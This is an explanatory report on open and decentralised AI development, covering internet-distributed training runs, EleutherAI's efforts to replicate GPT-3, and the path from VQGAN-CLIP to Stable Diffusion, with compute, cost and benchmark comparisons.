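Lidin and colleagues tested all three models without giving them worked examples, so INTELLECT-1's scores are lower here than in Prime Intellect's own tests. Covenant-72B scores about the same as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released 32 months earlier, in July 2023, and which was not a frontier system even then. Covenant-72B used a little over half as much training compute as Llama 2, but its developers had access to better collections of text. The comparison can't show how much the slow connections reduced the model's quality.

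Size and compute alone don't guarantee such a result. Consilience 40B, which Nous Research trained over the internet on 1.2 trillion tokens, used almost five times as much training compute as INTELLECT-1 but scored 24.2% on MMLU in the same tests, no better than guessing.

Covenant AI describes its run as the largest of its kind, but a rival, 0G Labs, disputes this. 0G Labs (2026) announced that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model with China Mobile in July 2025. The number of parameters alone does not show which run was larger, since a large model may have trained on little text. In March 2026, 0G Labs said it had begun to retrain the model publicly and would release the weights and test results when it finished. Until then, the evidence for its claim is mainly its own statements.

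### Reinforcement learning divides more easily

In post-training by reinforcement learning, as in self-play, the model has to produce many attempts at a task before it can learn from them, and separate computers can produce those attempts. Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-2. Contributors downloaded the current model, ran it on mathematics and programming problems and sent back its answers, and a trusted central cluster then updated the weights (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*). Contributors supplied about four times as much computation as the cluster, and Epoch AI counts more than 800 participating machines.

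Sending out the 62 gigabytes of new weights took 14 minutes on average. Contributors kept working in the meantime, using a model that was two or more updates old. In earlier trials on a small model, even a delay of four updates did no visible harm. To catch cheating, the software required each contributor to submit a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, which a trusted machine could check up to 100 times faster than the contributor had produced the answers.

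INTELLECT-2 improved only slightly on the model it started from, QwQ-32B, a finished reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 76.6% to 78.8%, and its score on the 2025 competition rose by 0.1 points, but its score on a test of following instructions fell by 1.9 points. INTELLECT-2 was about level with DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics, but so was QwQ-32B before Prime Intellect trained it further. The run therefore demonstrated a way of sharing the work of training, but it hardly counts as a small group matching R1.

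### Home computers

DiLoCo requires each participant to hold the whole model and the extra numbers needed to train it, so a home graphics card has enough memory only for a small model. Pluralis, another start-up, instead divides the model's layers among machines. Its 2026 run, Pluralis-8B, split the layers into seven stages. Each machine held one stage and passed its intermediate results to a machine holding the next. Compression shrank these results about a hundredfold. If a machine dropped out, the software sent its work to another machine holding the same stage.

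Avraham and colleagues report that 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Per unit of computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a centralised system of H100s. That is a considerable loss, but much better than EleutherAI had expected of pooled home hardware. The model's training error stayed close to that of a centralised comparison run.

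Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists rented cloud machines and small commercial operators among the contributors, as well as people with graphics cards at home, so even this was only partly a home project. An earlier run used over 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs, by Pluralis' count, but processed only 36.6 billion tokens. In September 2026 the company tested a 13-billion-parameter model on 62.4 billion tokens. Both were far smaller than Covenant-72B, as was Pluralis-8B, which used about one-eighteenth of Covenant-72B's training compute.

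### The distance to the frontier

INTELLECT-1 used 6 × 10²² FLOP and Covenant-72B about 4.8 × 10²³, estimated at six operations per parameter per token. DeepSeek V4 Pro used 20 times as much as Covenant-72B. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used a thousandth of the compute of the largest models at the time, such as xAI's Grok 4.

Epoch AI doesn't think bandwidth will prevent much larger runs. It estimates that stronger compression would allow a model eight times the size of INTELLECT-1. A model that large should also train on about eight times as much text, which would take 64 times as much compute in total. Covenant-72B has since come close to that size, but it trained on barely more text than INTELLECT-1, so it used only eight times as much compute.

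The compute used in internet training runs grew about 20-fold a year after 2020, or 600,000-fold in total, while the compute used in frontier runs grew about fivefold a year. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031, though Epoch AI itself considers this unlikely.

One reason for doubt is that rapid growth was easy when the runs were tiny. Training compute increased eightfold from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B over about 16 months, or a little under fivefold a year. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but at that rate internet training would not gain on the frontier.

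Another constraint is the supply of machines. The largest active network that Epoch AI found, which was then training Covenant-72B, performed about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about 1/300 of what a frontier data centre could. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸. At that rate, 100 days would be enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Bitcoin, whose participants earn money, has attracted equipment worth about $30 billion. The same sum spent on AI chips would pay for a frontier-sized training run.

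From these two cases, Epoch AI concludes that internet runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, and that the current pace could last three to six years. That duration looks optimistic, because growth of 20-fold a year would reach a factor of 50 in 16 months and a factor of 5,000 in less than three years, well before the projected date for catching up. The factor of 5,000 also assumes that contributors can earn as much from training models as they do from Bitcoin. Even a network that reached the frontier's compute would use it less efficiently because of its infrequent exchanges.

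A single donor can already supply more computing power than these networks. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announces an openly developed model trained on computing time donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori. With 23 billion active parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, the run needs about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B.

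## Open GPT models on donated computers: EleutherAI and the copies of GPT-3

Marin continues a practice that began years earlier, when students and volunteers trained language models on borrowed computers. They first tried to replicate GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI published only smaller versions at first and held back the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared misuse.

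In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the same size as GPT-2, on chips that Google lent him. He decided not to release it at the time. His code never matched GPT-2's full performance, and he could not find out why. That August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, released OpenGPT-2, a model of the same size. They estimated that it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing and reported that it predicted text about as well as the original on most of their tests. OpenGPT-2 came out six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and more than two months before OpenAI released the full model.

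GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, was much harder to replicate than GPT-2. It had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many, and OpenAI sold access to it without publishing the weights.

### A chat server and some free chips

After his GPT-2 attempt, Leahy still had access to Google's TPUs through the TPU Research Cloud, which lends chips to researchers for free. According to EleutherAI's history of its first year (EleutherAI, 2021), a few people on a Discord chat server decided to find out how large a model they could train on these chips, though they did not expect to get very far. In July 2020 they set up their own server, first called LibreAI and soon renamed EleutherAI.

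Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) write in *EleutherAI* that the group originally aimed to produce a publicly available replication of GPT-3. Most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields. There was no formal membership or pay. Anyone could join the server, read nearly all the discussions and offer to help.

Using the free TPUs took EleutherAI's members a lot of time. To run large models on them, they had to write their code in Mesh TensorFlow, an obscure library built on Google's TensorFlow, whose documentation they hated. They called the project GPT-Neo.

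The members also needed text to train on, because OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data. They were appalled by the quality of typical text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so they spent months assembling the Pile, a collection of over 825 gibibytes of text from 22 sources. It combines web pages with scientific papers, court opinions, patents, books, film subtitles, chat logs and program code. EleutherAI published a paper describing it on 1 January 2021.

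In his study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier estimates that the lack of ready-made datasets and data-processing code delayed EleutherAI's largest model by four weeks. He thinks the lack of open training code delayed it by another two months. The Pile saved later developers some of this work. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, confirmed to EleutherAI that it had trained its Jurassic-1 model on the Pile. The largest version of Jurassic-1 has 178 billion parameters, so a company with more money than EleutherAI used the volunteers' data to build a GPT-3-sized model before the volunteers could.

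### CoreWeave's terms

On 2 January 2021, EleutherAI announced an agreement with CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company. CoreWeave would supply the GPUs for a model on GPT-3's scale. In return, EleutherAI would thank the company prominently, distil the model into one that was easier to run, and publish the weights. Neither side would pay the other. EleutherAI's members had already planned to do the distillation and publish the weights.

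CoreWeave had its own reasons to help. Stella Biderman, one of EleutherAI's leaders, told members that the company was excited about open-source code and about breaking Microsoft's monopoly. CoreWeave also got a product out of the arrangement when the 20-billion-parameter model was ready a year later. It and a partner offered the model through a new online service a week before anyone could download the weights.

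The GPUs took most of 2021 to arrive because of a worldwide chip shortage. In the meantime, EleutherAI kept using Google's TPUs. It trained two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, then left them in storage for several months because it considered them trial runs. It published them on 21 March 2021 and was surprised by how many people wanted them.

Ben Wang and other members then wrote simpler training code for the TPUs and used spare chips to train GPT-J-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters. EleutherAI released it in June 2021. By that summer the group also had new code for GPUs, GPT-NeoX, which it said could handle models of 175 billion parameters or more, but the group was still waiting for the hardware.

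The cluster that CoreWeave eventually finished had twelve servers with eight A100 chips each, according to *GPT-NeoX-20B* by Black, Biderman and colleagues. The members needed two weeks to get its fast internal network working. They wanted to keep copies of the model from throughout its training so that researchers could study how it had developed. But they started the run without enough storage, so someone had to move the older copies elsewhere by hand. According to EleutherAI's second retrospective, members forgot to do this more than once, and the run crashed each time.

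Black and colleagues also could not search for the best training settings for a model this large. They used OpenAI's published settings and estimated the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step, from the values for the 13-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3. They later acknowledged that their settings were almost certainly not optimal, since their model and data differed from OpenAI's.

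EleutherAI planned to train GPT-NeoX-20B for one pass through the Pile, or about 300 billion tokens. The model was still improving at that point, so the team began a second pass and stopped on 25 January 2022. EleutherAI published the weights on 9 February. Its retrospective says that training ended after 400 billion tokens, but Black and colleagues describe 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens each, which add up to about 472 billion.

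### How far each model fell short

Each model's training compute is calculated using the rule of six operations per parameter for each training token. GPT-J was trained on about 402 billion tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of GPT-3's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ | 100% |
| GPT-J-6B | 6 billion | 402 billion | 1.4 × 10²² | 5% |
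| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | 472 billion | 5.7 × 10²² | 18% |

Cottier's estimate of GPT-NeoX-20B's compute is higher, at 9.3 × 10²² FLOP, but still less than a third of GPT-3's. Both estimates for GPT-NeoX-20B fall below the 10²³ FLOP he requires of a GPT-3-like model.

EleutherAI spent almost none of its own money on the 20-billion-parameter model, but the final run would have cost between $400,000 and $500,000 at Google Cloud's list price at the time, $2.93 an hour for each A100 chip. The team measured a speed of 117 trillion operations a second on each of its 96 chips, at which the final run needed about 58 days of uninterrupted computing. It took longer in practice, since someone on the web forum 4chan had spotted it by about 10 November, 76 days before it ended. Preliminary experiments used about half as much computing as the final run.

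OpenAI had trained GPT-3 in several sizes, so each EleutherAI model can be matched to the version it came closest to. The comparison on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, is typical when neither model is given worked examples first.

| EleutherAI model | LAMBADA score | Closest GPT-3 version | LAMBADA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 62.2% | 1.3 billion | 63.6% |
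| GPT-J-6B | 69.7% | 6.7 billion | 70.3% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 72.0% | 13 billion | 72.5% |

The full GPT-3 scored 76.2%. GPT-J roughly matched the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 about a year after OpenAI described it, and GPT-NeoX-20B came close to the 13-billion-parameter version after 20 months. But neither of these smaller versions was a frontier system even in 2020, because the full GPT-3 already existed.

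GPT-NeoX-20B could have been expected to do somewhat better. In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a formula that predicts a language model's loss from its number of parameters, *N*, and training tokens, *D*:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the error that remains however large the model and its dataset are. The second shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the model is trained on more text. The formula gives 2.00 for the full GPT-3, 2.09 for its 13-billion-parameter version and 2.04 for GPT-NeoX-20B. GPT-NeoX-20B should therefore have scored about halfway between the other two. The formula gives nearly equal values for GPT-J and the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, 2.11 and 2.13, in line with their scores.

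These predictions are rough, because DeepMind fitted the formula to its own text. Still, the borrowed settings and the data may both have hurt GPT-NeoX-20B's performance. Most developers of large models had begun to remove duplicate passages from their training text. EleutherAI used the Pile as it was, partly because it could not afford large experiments to check whether removing duplicates would help. Much of the Pile also consists of technical material, which helps little in predicting the last word of a story.

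GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B did consistently better at arithmetic than GPT-3 models of similar size, and the team suspected that the equations in the Pile were the reason. EleutherAI also used the Pile to build its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so code took fewer tokens than with GPT-2's tokenizer. A short function for calculating Fibonacci numbers takes 55 tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer and 39 with EleutherAI's. Across the whole Pile, EleutherAI's tokenizer uses about 10% fewer tokens, so 472 billion of its tokens contain more text than the same number of OpenAI's.

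EleutherAI could make a fairer comparison with a 13-billion-parameter model that Facebook's researchers had published with their FairSeq software, because it could run every test on that model. GPT-NeoX-20B did better on 22 of 32 tests, worse on four and about the same on six. Giving the models five worked examples raised GPT-NeoX-20B's average score by 6 points and the FairSeq model's by only 2. EleutherAI could not afford to run the longer tests through OpenAI's paid service, so it couldn't tell whether GPT-3 would have gained as much.

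Small choices in testing can outweigh such differences. A developer can score MMLU by checking whether the model prefers the letter of the right answer, or whether it prefers the text. EleutherAI found that switching from the letter to the text raised scores by about as much as going from 6.7 to 175 billion parameters. The group's first announcement also wrongly reported that GPT-NeoX-20B did worse than the FairSeq model on standard language tests, because of a mistake in the software that merged the pieces of the model into one file.

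### The models that did reach GPT-3's level

Developers with more money than EleutherAI were the first to match GPT-3. In its study, Rethink Priorities counts DeepMind's Gopher as the first better model. DeepMind finished it seven months after GPT-3's publication, but outsiders could not download it. The first openly available model to match GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, which came out in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3 and three months after GPT-NeoX-20B.

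Meta published the training code, but researchers had to apply for the weights, so the model was only partly "openly available". Cottier estimates that hundreds to thousands of researchers could have got permission.

Meta's copy was much cheaper than the original.

| Cottier's best estimate | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
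| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The cost estimates for GPT-3 are very uncertain, and Cottier's 90% range for its final training run is $5 million to $33 million. He attributes most of the saving to newer chips, since the A100s that Meta used can be up to six times as efficient for this work as GPT-3's V100s. By then developers could also download Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, two packages for splitting a large model among many chips, and EleutherAI built its own code on both.

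OPT-175B's status as a replication is doubtful. After Cottier published his study, readers told him that people who used the model found it much worse than GPT-3, despite the similar scores. He replied that if he were starting again, he would probably not count it as a successful replication. If OPT-175B is excluded, nobody had replicated GPT-3 in his strict sense during the two years he examined, although several developers had built models that were as good or better.

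Cottier's 85% confidence that no small group had built a model of GPT-3's class alone is based on a survey of 13 such models up to September 2022. AI21 Labs probably came closest to an exception. It finished its largest Jurassic-1 model around June 2021, about a year after GPT-3, and Cottier rates the two models as similar. But the company had reportedly raised $34.5 million, far more than a volunteer group could spend.

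University researchers could take part if somebody paid for the computing. In August 2022, a group at Tsinghua University in Beijing announced GLM-130B, a Chinese and English model with 130 billion parameters. The start-up Zhipu had lent the group 96 servers with eight A100s each, eight times as many servers as EleutherAI had. The group reported that GLM-130B beat GPT-3 by one point on MMLU and four on LAMBADA. Developers tend to publicise their best results, but Cottier thought the model was probably better than GPT-3 overall.

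The BigScience collaboration released BLOOM, the best example of what public money could do, in July 2022, 26 months after GPT-3. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, and anyone could download it. Stas Bekman of Hugging Face, who appears to have contributed most to the model's development, told Cottier that a few dozen people worked on its design but the engineering group had only about three.

The French state's computing time was worth an estimated $3.4 million, twice Cottier's estimate for OPT-175B's final run. He rates BLOOM's performance as similar to GPT-3's and says he is generally about 80% confident in such ratings. But BigScience trained BLOOM on 46 human languages, and English made up less than a third of its text, so BLOOM learned from much less English than GPT-3 did. This probably made it weaker in English and more useful in other languages.

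*Drivers of large language model diffusion*, another part of Cottier's study, reports that after OPT-175B came out, most of those who obtained a model of this kind got one that its developer had released instead of building their own.

### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters

Cottier counts GPT-NeoX as an unsuccessful attempt to replicate GPT-3, because the resulting model was smaller and clearly weaker. A participant who posts as cfoster0 objected that the group could have scaled up to 175 billion parameters but chose not to.

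EleutherAI probably did have the skills. Besides writing code for a model of that size, it made good use of its hardware. Cottier's formula for the cost of a training project shows how much this matters:

budget = K × Q × c × D / U

*Q* is the compute of the final run, and *c* is the list price of an operation on a chip running at full speed. For GPT-3 on rented A100s, their product is about $0.8 million. *U* is the fraction of the chips' full speed the team achieves, *D* is the fraction of the list price it pays, and *K* is the project's total compute divided by that of the final run.

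A fairly inexperienced team might reach 30% of full speed and use five times the compute of the final run. With a typical discount for renting chips for a year (*D* = 0.63), it would need almost $9 million. Cottier concludes that about $10 million would be enough for four people with two years' experience of large language models between them. EleutherAI reached 37.5% of full speed and used only 1.5 times the compute of its final run. If it had done equally well on a copy of GPT-3, it would have spent about $2 million at the same discount.

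That assumption is optimistic. Biderman told Cottier that the group had learned a lot from its smaller models, had tested less than it should have, and had probably been a bit lucky. Larger models also bring new engineering problems. But Sid Black, who did most of the work on the 20-billion-parameter model, told Cottier that a lack of computing power had limited the team more than a lack of talent. Cottier was 65% confident that with enough computing power the team could have replicated GPT-3 by February 2022.

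The hardware is harder to reconcile with cfoster0's account. At the speed the team achieved on CoreWeave's 96 chips, training GPT-3 would have taken about 325 days, even with no crashes. Finishing in the 58 days that GPT-NeoX-20B took would have required more than 500 chips. CoreWeave had agreed to support a model of GPT-3's size, so it might have supplied more chips later or let EleutherAI use the cluster for most of a year. The group may have turned down such an opportunity, but its choice would have been between a 20-billion-parameter model within months and a much larger one a year or more later, and only if CoreWeave stayed patient.

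Hoffmann's formula, published by DeepMind, soon provided a better reason not to build the larger model. Using it, Cottier calculated that a developer could match GPT-3's loss with only 15 billion parameters by training on 1.17 trillion tokens. This would take 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of GPT-3's compute, or about 108 days on EleutherAI's cluster, and almost four times as much text as the Pile contained. By December 2022 Cottier thought that a group like EleutherAI could replicate GPT-3's performance if it could collect that much text. EleutherAI had seen a hint that more training could improve a model without making it larger when its own model kept improving on a second pass through the Pile, but the formula came out two months after that run ended.

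By then the group was losing the people who could have tried. Phang and colleagues say that volunteers often lost interest in a project or delivered their part late or not at all. After the release of GPT-NeoX-20B, several leading members took paid work elsewhere. Leahy, who had found that he could not get people to do boring tasks without paying them, co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety company. Wang and Leo Gao joined OpenAI, which had made GPT-3. EleutherAI had also done early work on image generation, and Stability AI hired most of the members with experience in it.

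EleutherAI says the problem was that it taught people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asked them to work for nothing. As members left, the server became quieter, which gave the others less reason to stay. Biderman turned down offers from language-model companies and spent the summer of 2022 planning to reorganise the group as a nonprofit research institute. She also helped core contributors find funding to work for the group part-time, and Stability AI provided support.

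The revived group did not resume its attempt to replicate GPT-3. GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest freely available language model when it came out, but by the end of 2022 it was tied with two others for sixth place, and the largest was as big as GPT-3. EleutherAI had wanted a model of that size mainly so that researchers could study it, and they could now download one that someone else had trained. Its next major release was Pythia, a set of models with 19 million to 13 billion parameters for studying how language models change during training.

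## Open image generation: from VQGAN-CLIP to Stable Diffusion

While EleutherAI waited for the chips to train a large language model, some of its members were making pictures from written descriptions. They mostly did this without training anything, using networks that OpenAI and a German university had released.

In January 2021 OpenAI presented DALL-E, a 12-billion-parameter model that generated images from text, and CLIP, which scored how well an image matched a text. OpenAI published weights for CLIP but kept DALL-E private.

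CLIP has two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that turns a text into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption produce lists pointing in nearly the same direction. The cosine of the angle between the two lists measures how well a picture and a text match, and a perfect match scores 1. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI gathered the pairs with about 500,000 search queries, keeping up to 20,000 pairs for each, and never released the collection.

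### Steering other people's generators

Katherine Crowson, who worked with EleutherAI, combined CLIP with VQGAN, an image generator by Patrick Esser, Robin Rombach and Björn Ommer of Heidelberg University. VQGAN can turn a compact grid of numbers, *z*, into a picture, but it takes no instructions in words. Crowson made her method, VQGAN-CLIP, public in April 2021. Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *VQGAN-CLIP*, describe the procedure:

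1. VQGAN turns a random *z* into a picture.
2. The program makes many altered copies of the picture by cropping, flipping, recolouring and adding noise.
3. CLIP compares each copy with the text, and the program averages the results. A single copy would give an erratic score.
4. The program calculates how each number in *z* affected the average, changes *z* slightly to improve it, and returns to step 1.

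After 400 rounds the picture usually resembles the description. The calculation in step 4 is the one that developers use in training, but here the program adjusts the picture and leaves both networks' weights alone. It minimises

loss = L_CLIP + α × (average of z²)

where *L_CLIP* measures the mismatch between picture and text. The second term pushes unneeded numbers in *z* towards zero, which removes patches of stray texture.

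Ryan Murdock developed a very similar technique at the same time but did not release it, so this was a multiple discovery in Cottier's sense.

VQGAN and CLIP together had 227 million parameters, about one-fiftieth as many as DALL-E, and fitted on a graphics card that Google's Colab service offered to anyone with a free account. But the method was slow. Crowson and colleagues write that a picture took under three minutes in Colab, but they measured almost 16 minutes on the K80, the card they expected free users to get. On a faster V100, VQGAN-CLIP took 188 seconds, while minDALL-E, a 1.3-billion-parameter imitation of DALL-E, took 16 seconds after about 800 V100-hours of training. Crowson and colleagues estimate that training minDALL-E takes less computing overall after about 16,000 pictures. Commercial websites had used VQGAN-CLIP over 10 million times by 2022, so although avoiding training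 saved experimenters money, it wasted computing once the method became popular.

The team also asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how well pictures matched twelve descriptions. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6, minDALL-E 2.7, and the better of two small versions of GLIDE, OpenAI's successor to DALL-E, 3.3. Raters saw the best of five pictures from each rival but one unselected picture from VQGAN-CLIP. However, the team chose the descriptions, and many called for paintings or fantasy art, where distortions matter less than in a photograph. OpenAI had refused the researchers access to the full DALL-E and GLIDE, so their claim to have outperformed these systems holds only for the small public substitutes.

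A better generator became available on 19 July 2021, when OpenAI released several diffusion models, which produce a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. OpenAI had trained them on ImageNet and was willing to publish them because it believed they could generate only the kinds of object in that collection. Six days later Crowson had a program that used CLIP to steer the noise removal towards any description, a method called CLIP-guided diffusion. EleutherAI called the results of this method and of VQGAN-CLIP "clearly worse" than DALL-E's, but the two methods required at least tens of thousands fewer GPU-hours of training.

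Users also found that adding "unreal engine", the name of a video-game graphics program, to a prompt greatly improved the pictures, because CLIP was trained on web captions, which often mention the program beside polished images. By July 2021, a bot running on EleutherAI's spare chips had generated over 35,000 pictures for visitors to its chat server.

Boris Dayma and other volunteers took the more conventional route of training a small model similar to DALL-E. They built DALL-E mini (unrelated to minDALL-E) in July 2021 at a Hugging Face and Google programming event. It had about 1/27 as many parameters as DALL-E and trained for three days on a single TPU machine. An enlarged version became hugely popular online in June 2022, even though the faces it generated were smeared. OpenAI had already presented DALL-E 2 by then.

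### Removing noise from a compressed picture

Diffusion models made good pictures but cost too much for most university groups. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, put the training of the strongest ones at 150 to 1,000 days on a V100. They argued that much of this effort went into details too fine for people to notice. Their method, latent diffusion, first compresses the picture and then works on the compressed version. Stable Diffusion uses it as follows:

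1. **Compress.** An encoder network, which the researchers train beforehand, shrinks the picture eightfold in each direction. A picture of 512 × 512 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 786,432 values in all. The compressed version has 64 × 64 positions with four values each, or 16,384, which is 48 times fewer.
2. **Learn to remove noise.** The training program adds a random amount of noise, *ε*, to the compressed picture. A second network receives the noisy version, *z_t*, and the noise level, *t*, and has to predict the noise. Training reduces the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, text)‖², the squared error of that prediction.
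3. **Guide by text.** A text encoder turns the caption into a list of vectors. At several layers, each position in the picture gives the most weight to the vectors most relevant to it. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where *Q* comes from the picture and *K* and *V* come from the text.
4. **Generate and decode.** To draw a new picture, the program starts with 64 × 64 × 4 random values, removes noise over many steps and passes the result once through a decoder, which restores the full size.

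Cutting the number of values 48-fold reduces the computation needed for training by less than 48-fold, because the network still does a lot of work on each value. In a test on filling gaps in photographs, Rombach and colleagues compared networks with equal numbers of parameters. Those that worked on compressed pictures, with about a sixteenth as many values, trained roughly three times as fast. Shrinking pictures by a factor of 4 to 16 in each direction worked best. A factor of 32 lost detail that further training couldn't restore, while a factor of 2 left training slow.

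Researchers usually score such models by their Fréchet inception distance, or FID. An image-recognition network converts real and generated pictures into lists of features, and the FID compares the means (*μ*) and covariances (*Σ*) of the two sets:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

On COCO, a standard set of photographs with captions, latent diffusion scored 12.63, where lower is better. This was close to the 12.24 scored by GLIDE, which had about four times as many parameters. Latent diffusion reached that score with classifier-free guidance, a technique from Google researchers. At each step the program predicts the noise once with the text and once without it, then increases the difference between the two predictions, in this case by half. Without this technique, latent diffusion scored 23.31.

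The comparison includes a Meta model from March 2022, so the researchers must have added it when they revised their paper that April. A university group with a partner at a start-up had therefore roughly matched GLIDE on this test within four months of its publication.

### Data from volunteers, chips from a start-up

The text-to-image version of latent diffusion needed hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, which volunteers had just collected. Phil Wang, a programmer, had published code for training models like DALL-E, and the community around that code founded LAION, a German nonprofit. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) presented 400 million image-caption pairs, as many as OpenAI had used for CLIP.

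LAION then collected a much larger set, LAION-5B, which it released in March 2022. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team searched Common Crawl for pictures with "alt-text", the descriptions that website owners write for people who can't see an image. About 300 small cloud machines downloaded the pictures, each handling 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. At that rate, 50 billion pictures would take four to six months. CLIP then scored how well each picture matched its text, and LAION discarded English pairs below 0.28 and others below 0.26. This removed about 90% of the pairs and left 5.85 billion, 2.32 billion of them in English.

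Without CLIP, people would have had to check the captions of billions of pictures, which no volunteer group could have done. According to LAION, members of its chat server ran some of the downloading and scoring on their own computers, and Hugging Face, Stability AI and a sponsor called doodlebot supplied more computing power. LAION distributed links and captions instead of the pictures themselves.

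To test the data, LAION trained its own versions of CLIP on a German public supercomputer, using 128 to 400 A100s. The scores below measure how accurately models recognised ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet's labels.

| CLIP design | OpenAI's original | Trained on LAION-400M | Trained on LAION's 2.32 billion English pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (small) | 63.3% | 62.9% | 65.7% |
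| ViT-L/14 (large) | 75.6% | 72.8% | 75.2% |

The large model trained on the bigger dataset also averaged 54.6% over 35 tasks, against 55.7% for the original. This just meets Cottier's 2% threshold, so it counts as a strict replication, which EleutherAI never achieved. It came about 21 months after OpenAI presented CLIP. The replication was not fully independent, because LAION had used OpenAI's CLIP to select the training data, and LAION needed almost six times as many image-text pairs to get that close.

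Stable Diffusion combined latent diffusion with this dataset. Rombach, by then at LMU Munich, led the work with Esser, who had moved to the video-software start-up Runway.

| What Stable Diffusion needed | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| Method and model design | The Heidelberg and Munich research group, with Runway |
| Computing | Stability AI, on its cluster at Amazon Web Services (AWS) |
| Pictures and captions | LAION, from Common Crawl |
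| Filter for the captions | OpenAI's CLIP |
| Text encoder | OpenAI's CLIP, in its ViT-L/14 version |

The earlier latent diffusion model had trained its own text encoder. Stable Diffusion instead used a pretrained encoder and left it unchanged, an approach that CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* credits to the paper on Imagen, Google's image generator. Google in turn trained Imagen partly on LAION-400M, so a frontier developer used the volunteers' data, just as AI21 Labs had used the Pile.

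Stability AI also used testers' ratings to improve the training data. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* describes how a program trained on these ratings selected a subset of LAION-5B for beauty. Later stages of training used such subsets.

In LMU Munich's *Revolutionizing image generation by AI* (2022), Ommer, who leads the Munich group, credited the sponsor's extra computing power and the additional training examples with making the group's model one of the most powerful of its kind.

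### What the $600,000 covers

The figure for Stable Diffusion's training cost comes from a tweet by Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI. The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000* reports his figures of 256 A100s, about 150,000 GPU-hours and a market price of about $600,000. Rombach and Esser's model card lists the same number of GPUs and GPU-hours.

The total of 150,000 hours is consistent with Stability AI's statement that the training took place over the previous month, since 256 chips would each have to run for 586 hours, or 24 days. The 4,000 A100s mentioned in its announcement were the whole cluster, which could have done this much work in a day and a half. The model card lists four successive versions of the model but only one total, so it is unclear how much of the project the hours include.

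The dollar figure depends on the hourly price per chip. Mostaque's numbers work out to $4 per chip-hour, close to the $4.10 that AWS charged customers without a contract. At the Google price of $2.93 used above for GPT-NeoX-20B, the same hours would cost $440,000. Stability AI rented thousands of chips and probably paid less than either price.

The $600,000 also excludes what others had already paid for: LAION's work, the Munich group's earlier experiments, and the training of Stable Diffusion's text encoder. The encoder was a version of CLIP that OpenAI had trained for 12 days on 256 V100s.

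Mostaque guessed that DALL-E 2 had taken about a million A100-hours, including its own version of CLIP and the networks that enlarge its pictures. Stable Diffusion took about 150,000, or 15% of that estimate. GPT-NeoX-20B used a similar share of GPT-3's compute, 18%, and a similar number of A100-hours, about 134,000. Yet Stable Diffusion came much closer to matching DALL-E 2 than GPT-NeoX-20B did to matching GPT-3. Latent diffusion and OpenAI's text encoder probably explain much of the difference, though a competitor's guess about DALL-E 2's compute is weak evidence.

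### Four months after DALL-E 2

Stability AI gave about 1,000 researchers access to Stable Diffusion on 10 August 2022 and released it to everyone on 22 August, according to ActuIA. The public release came about four and a half months after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April and about three months after Google announced Imagen in May. The real lag was longer, because OpenAI and Google had built their models before announcing them.

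Stable Diffusion did give the public more access than DALL-E 2 or Imagen. OpenAI kept a waiting list for DALL-E 2 until late September 2022, and Google had not released Imagen. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, Willison (2022) stressed that Stability AI had released the entire model. The model ran on a home graphics card with about 7 gigabytes of memory.

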